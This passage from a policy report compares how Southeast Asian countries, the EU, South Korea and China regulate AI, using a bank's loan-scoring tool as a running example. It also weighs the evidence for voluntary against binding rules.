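They also found no general channel for reporting serious incidents under the Act. Korea's guidelines for financial companies do call for an immediate report when an AI incident threatens or might threaten the financial system. Reporting near misses is useful, but the guidelines are voluntary, and a loan tool could refuse good borrowers unnoticed without threatening the financial system.

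No fines or suspensions under South Korea's AI Basic Act are known. The country's privacy regulator, which has a longer record, had the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its chatbot in February 2025. Downloads resumed in April after the company changed how it handled personal data. As in Southeast Asia, officials enforced an older law before the AI law.

### China's tests before release

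China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt tools that organisations use only internally. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots, needs a security assessment and registration before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement.

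Unlike the EU and Korea, China sets numerical pass marks for models. Under the technical requirements accompanying the measures, a company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer.

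ASEAN's guides would be easier to apply if they had pass marks like these. But China's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to subvert state power, and also covers discrimination and commercial abuses. A model can score well partly by refusing to criticise the government, so a high score is a poor measure of how safe it is for users.

China has also applied its rules more often than the EU or Korea. The regulator had registered more than 300 services by the end of 2024. It publishes their names but not their scores. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, it reported dealing with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents. That is far more than Europe's handful of inquiries, though "dealing with" a product could range from issuing a warning to removing it. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the measures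 and fine the company under older laws on cybersecurity and personal data.

### The loan tool in seven jurisdictions

The table shows how each jurisdiction treats the bank's original tool, which makes a recommendation to a loan officer, who then decides. The entries describe the position in early December 2026 unless they give a later date.

| Jurisdiction | Who must test | Who sees the result | Who can stop use | Penalty |
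|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Nobody by law; MAS expects the bank to test | The bank, and MAS if it asks | MAS | None for departing from guidance; closer supervision |
| Indonesia | The bank must assess data risks; OJK expects it to test | The bank, and OJK if it asks | OJK | Up to 2% of annual revenue under data law, but no authority yet to impose it |
| Vietnam | Probably nobody under the AI law; the developer if the tool decides automatically | The developer, and inspectors if they ask | The science ministry | Suspension and compensation; AI fines unclear |
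| Thailand | Nobody under an AI law; the central bank expects the bank to test | The bank, and the central bank if it asks | The central bank | None in the guidelines; ordinary supervision |
| EU | The developer, from December 2027 | The developer, and the supervisor if it asks | The national supervisor | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, from December 2027 |
| South Korea | Nobody clearly; the company must manage risks if the tool is high-impact | The company, and the ministry if it investigates | The science ministry or financial supervisor | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order, after the grace period |
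| China | The bank, under data and online lending rules | The bank, and regulators if they ask | The financial regulator | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for serious data breaches |

China's generative AI measures do not cover the tool, because it scores people and does not produce content. The bank would instead have to assess the effects of automated decisions under the personal data law and, if it lends online, check its risk models under banking rules.

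All seven leave most of the testing to the company that sells or uses the tool. None limits the gap between the approval rates for salaried workers and market traders, which was 25 points in the bank's test. A strict supervisor in Singapore might therefore question the gap sooner than an authority in the EU, where the developer can assess its own tool and the high-risk duties have not started.

The rejected trader would be best protected in the EU, mainly because of other laws. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank could therefore still be subject to the data protection rules even if a loan officer approves hundreds of recommendations a day. Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit law has also required member states to let applicants ask for an explanation and a human review.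 The trader could use these rights without knowing about the 25-point gap.

### How two studies code the rules

Two studies from August 2026 compare AI rules across countries. Schwab and colleagues cover 20 jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. Singapore is the only ASEAN member among them, so the study does not assess Vietnam's law. The researchers read the original texts and included only documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to it.

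They then recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they noted its legal force and who has the duty. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Most trackers leave such cases blank, so a reader cannot tell whether a country has no rule or nobody looked.

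The result was 382 provisions in 101 documents, with only 22 per cent of the provisions in binding law. Singapore has 13 documents, three of them binding, and covers all four subjects. On evaluation, Singapore, like India, publishes test methods but does not require anyone to use them. Its incident reporting provision is a plan for a system that does not yet operate. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a government body that evaluates AI, only the EU had given that body the power to act on its findings.

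The study's sections on finance support the argument that MAS can make guidance nearly compulsory. The five financial documents it covers are all non-binding, but it codes 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable because the authority that issued each one supervises the companies it addresses. However, none of the five comes from Singapore. MAS published its final guidelines after the study's July cutoff, and its earlier guidance deals with AI in general. The study therefore leaves out what may be the strongest part of Singapore's system.

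Prabhakar and colleagues score the EU and seven countries, including Singapore, South Korea and China. They rate each criterion on a scale with described levels and tie every score to a particular provision. The criteria include how well national policies cover serious risks, whether institutions can carry out those policies, and what protection affected people get. A country's wealth, computing power and AI workforce do not count towards its score.

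Schwab and colleagues describe Singapore and Japan as relying heavily on coordination and guidance for industry. Japan's 2025 AI law uses guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. However, a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", because they fear losing government contracts. Companies might ignore the same guidance from a ministry that buys little from them.

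Neither study measures what happens in practice. Under Schwab and colleagues' method, two countries with the same text would get the same coding even if one had 40 inspectors and the other had none. The method's categories also come partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU unsurprisingly covers them most completely. Low scores for ASEAN members would show that duties are missing, but not that their banks test less.

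### The case for voluntary rules

Voluntary guidance is quick to write. Singapore had a framework for AI agents in January 2026, when many companies were only starting to use them. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and its high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years later. But guidance can also be slow to take effect. MAS will not apply its expectations on life-cycle controls until October 2028, ten months after the EU's rules for loan tools are due to start.

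The voluntary approach is also cheaper for companies, and the EU's experience suggests that cost matters. Besides delaying the high-risk rules, EU lawmakers weakened a duty to train staff in AI because it burdened small firms. A start-up in Phnom Penh would find European paperwork even harder to afford. But testing can be cheap, as it was for the road-safety chatbot in Singapore's assurance pilot, so cost is a better argument against requiring elaborate documentation than against requiring companies to run a short test and report the result.

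Governments can also use guidance to learn what works before they legislate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, but people may get hurt if they wait for conclusive evidence. Guidance reduces the first risk but does little about the second as long as ASEAN does not track who uses its guides. Binding rules are also easier to revise than this argument implies, since the EU took about eight months to amend its Act.

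Liu makes the best case for ASEAN's arrangement. In the abstract that Solum reproduces, Liu finds that the regional guides provide a shared minimum of principles, close to those of the OECD, UNESCO, the UN and APEC. Above that minimum, Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore have each designed a different framework. The four frameworks differ on which AI systems to cover, how to classify risk, who is liable and which institutions are in charge. None reproduces the EU AI Act, so Liu rejects the common view of ASEAN members as "rule-takers" and concludes that the arrangement works largely as intended.

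There is good evidence for letting each country design its own rules, but shared principles alone do not guarantee people a minimum level of protection. Two governments can both endorse fairness while only one gives people who are refused a loan a way to complain. As with Vietnam's law, it is also unclear how much the ASEAN guides contributed to these national rules.

Liu sees the next challenge as making the different systems work together. A developer that sells one loan tool in four countries may have to prepare a risk dossier in Vietnam, appoint a legal representative in Thailand and answer a central bank's questions in Singapore. If all four countries accepted the same test report, the developer would save money, and the countries would not need identical laws. Liu also warns that members may disagree about what "trustworthy" means. Some may judge a system by its performance and others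 by its country of origin, and a government that trusts a model because of its origin has less reason to test it.

### The case for binding rules

A binding duty applies even to companies that would rather not comply. Meta could decline to sign the EU's code of practice, but it still has to follow the AI Act. In Singapore, a company that sells companion chatbots can decline to follow any of the frameworks. This ability to opt out is the main weakness of voluntary guidance outside closely supervised industries.

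Binding rules also give regulators access to evidence. In the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries, the AI Office first accepted voluntary documents, found them inadequate and could then send formal requests. For AI systems under its direct supervision, the office can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can fine a company for each day it refuses to cooperate, up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover or income.

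The EU can also turn a company's promises into binding commitments and must publish the decision. Indonesia had no such procedure when it accepted an unpublished letter from X about Grok. However, the EU's inspectors can enter only premises inside the EU.

Remedies for people harmed by AI are a weaker argument for binding rules than they first appear. The EU AI Act mostly provides for complaints, explanations and fines, and the fines go to the authorities. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. New EU rules on defective products cover software from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for harms such as a wrongly refused loan. Vietnam goes further, with a no-fault compensation rule for high-risk systems.

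A duty also protects people only if someone notices when a company breaks it. Schwab and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the prohibitions in their sample did not specify how anyone would detect a violation. Absolute bans were worse on this measure than conditional ones, because many sit in criminal laws or ethics charters that rely on complaints. An ASEAN member that copied these bans would gain strongly worded rules but little added protection.

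### Whether Southeast Asia benefits from other countries' laws

ASEAN members might get some of the benefits of binding rules without passing any. If a European law makes a developer improve a model that it sells everywhere, users in Manila get the improvement too. Switzerland has no binding rules of its own on general-purpose AI, which an expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues attributed to reliance on the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU.

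Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. Schwab and colleagues relay Christoph's argument that compliance with AI rules is easy to divide by country, since a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full risk documents only to European customers. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that separate models for each market would cost too much. Both arguments can be right because they concern different duties. Southeast Asian users are likely to benefit from changes to training, but probably not from a complaints office in Brussels.

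In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. Shortly before restoring service, OpenAI gave users worldwide a way to keep their conversations out of training. It introduced an age check only in Italy and a form for objecting to data use only in the EU. Users in ASEAN countries therefore got the training opt-out but not the age check or the objection form. The timing suggests that Italy's order influenced the worldwide change, but does not prove it.

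Changes to a model may also work less well in Southeast Asian languages. European regulators have good reason to ask how a model behaves in Polish but almost none to ask about Khmer. A developer could satisfy them with safeguards that fail on the kinds of requests about local customs that models handled poorly in the regional benchmarks. Governments in the region would have to test for such failures themselves or ask developers to.

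Foreign laws can also make models worse for users in the region. Chinese developers publish many of the free models that local companies download, and some have trained them to avoid subjects that are sensitive in Beijing. A Jakarta newspaper that builds a research assistant on one of these models may get evasive answers about Chinese politics, even though Indonesian law does not require them.

The most dependable benefit to ASEAN of binding rules elsewhere may be the safety documents that developers must already prepare for the EU. Developers could share these with a bank in Kuala Lumpur with little extra effort. The bank has no legal right to most of them, but it can require them in its contract. Vietnam already accepts equivalent international documents in its risk dossiers, and other ASEAN members could do the same while asking separately for tests on local borrowers and in local languages.
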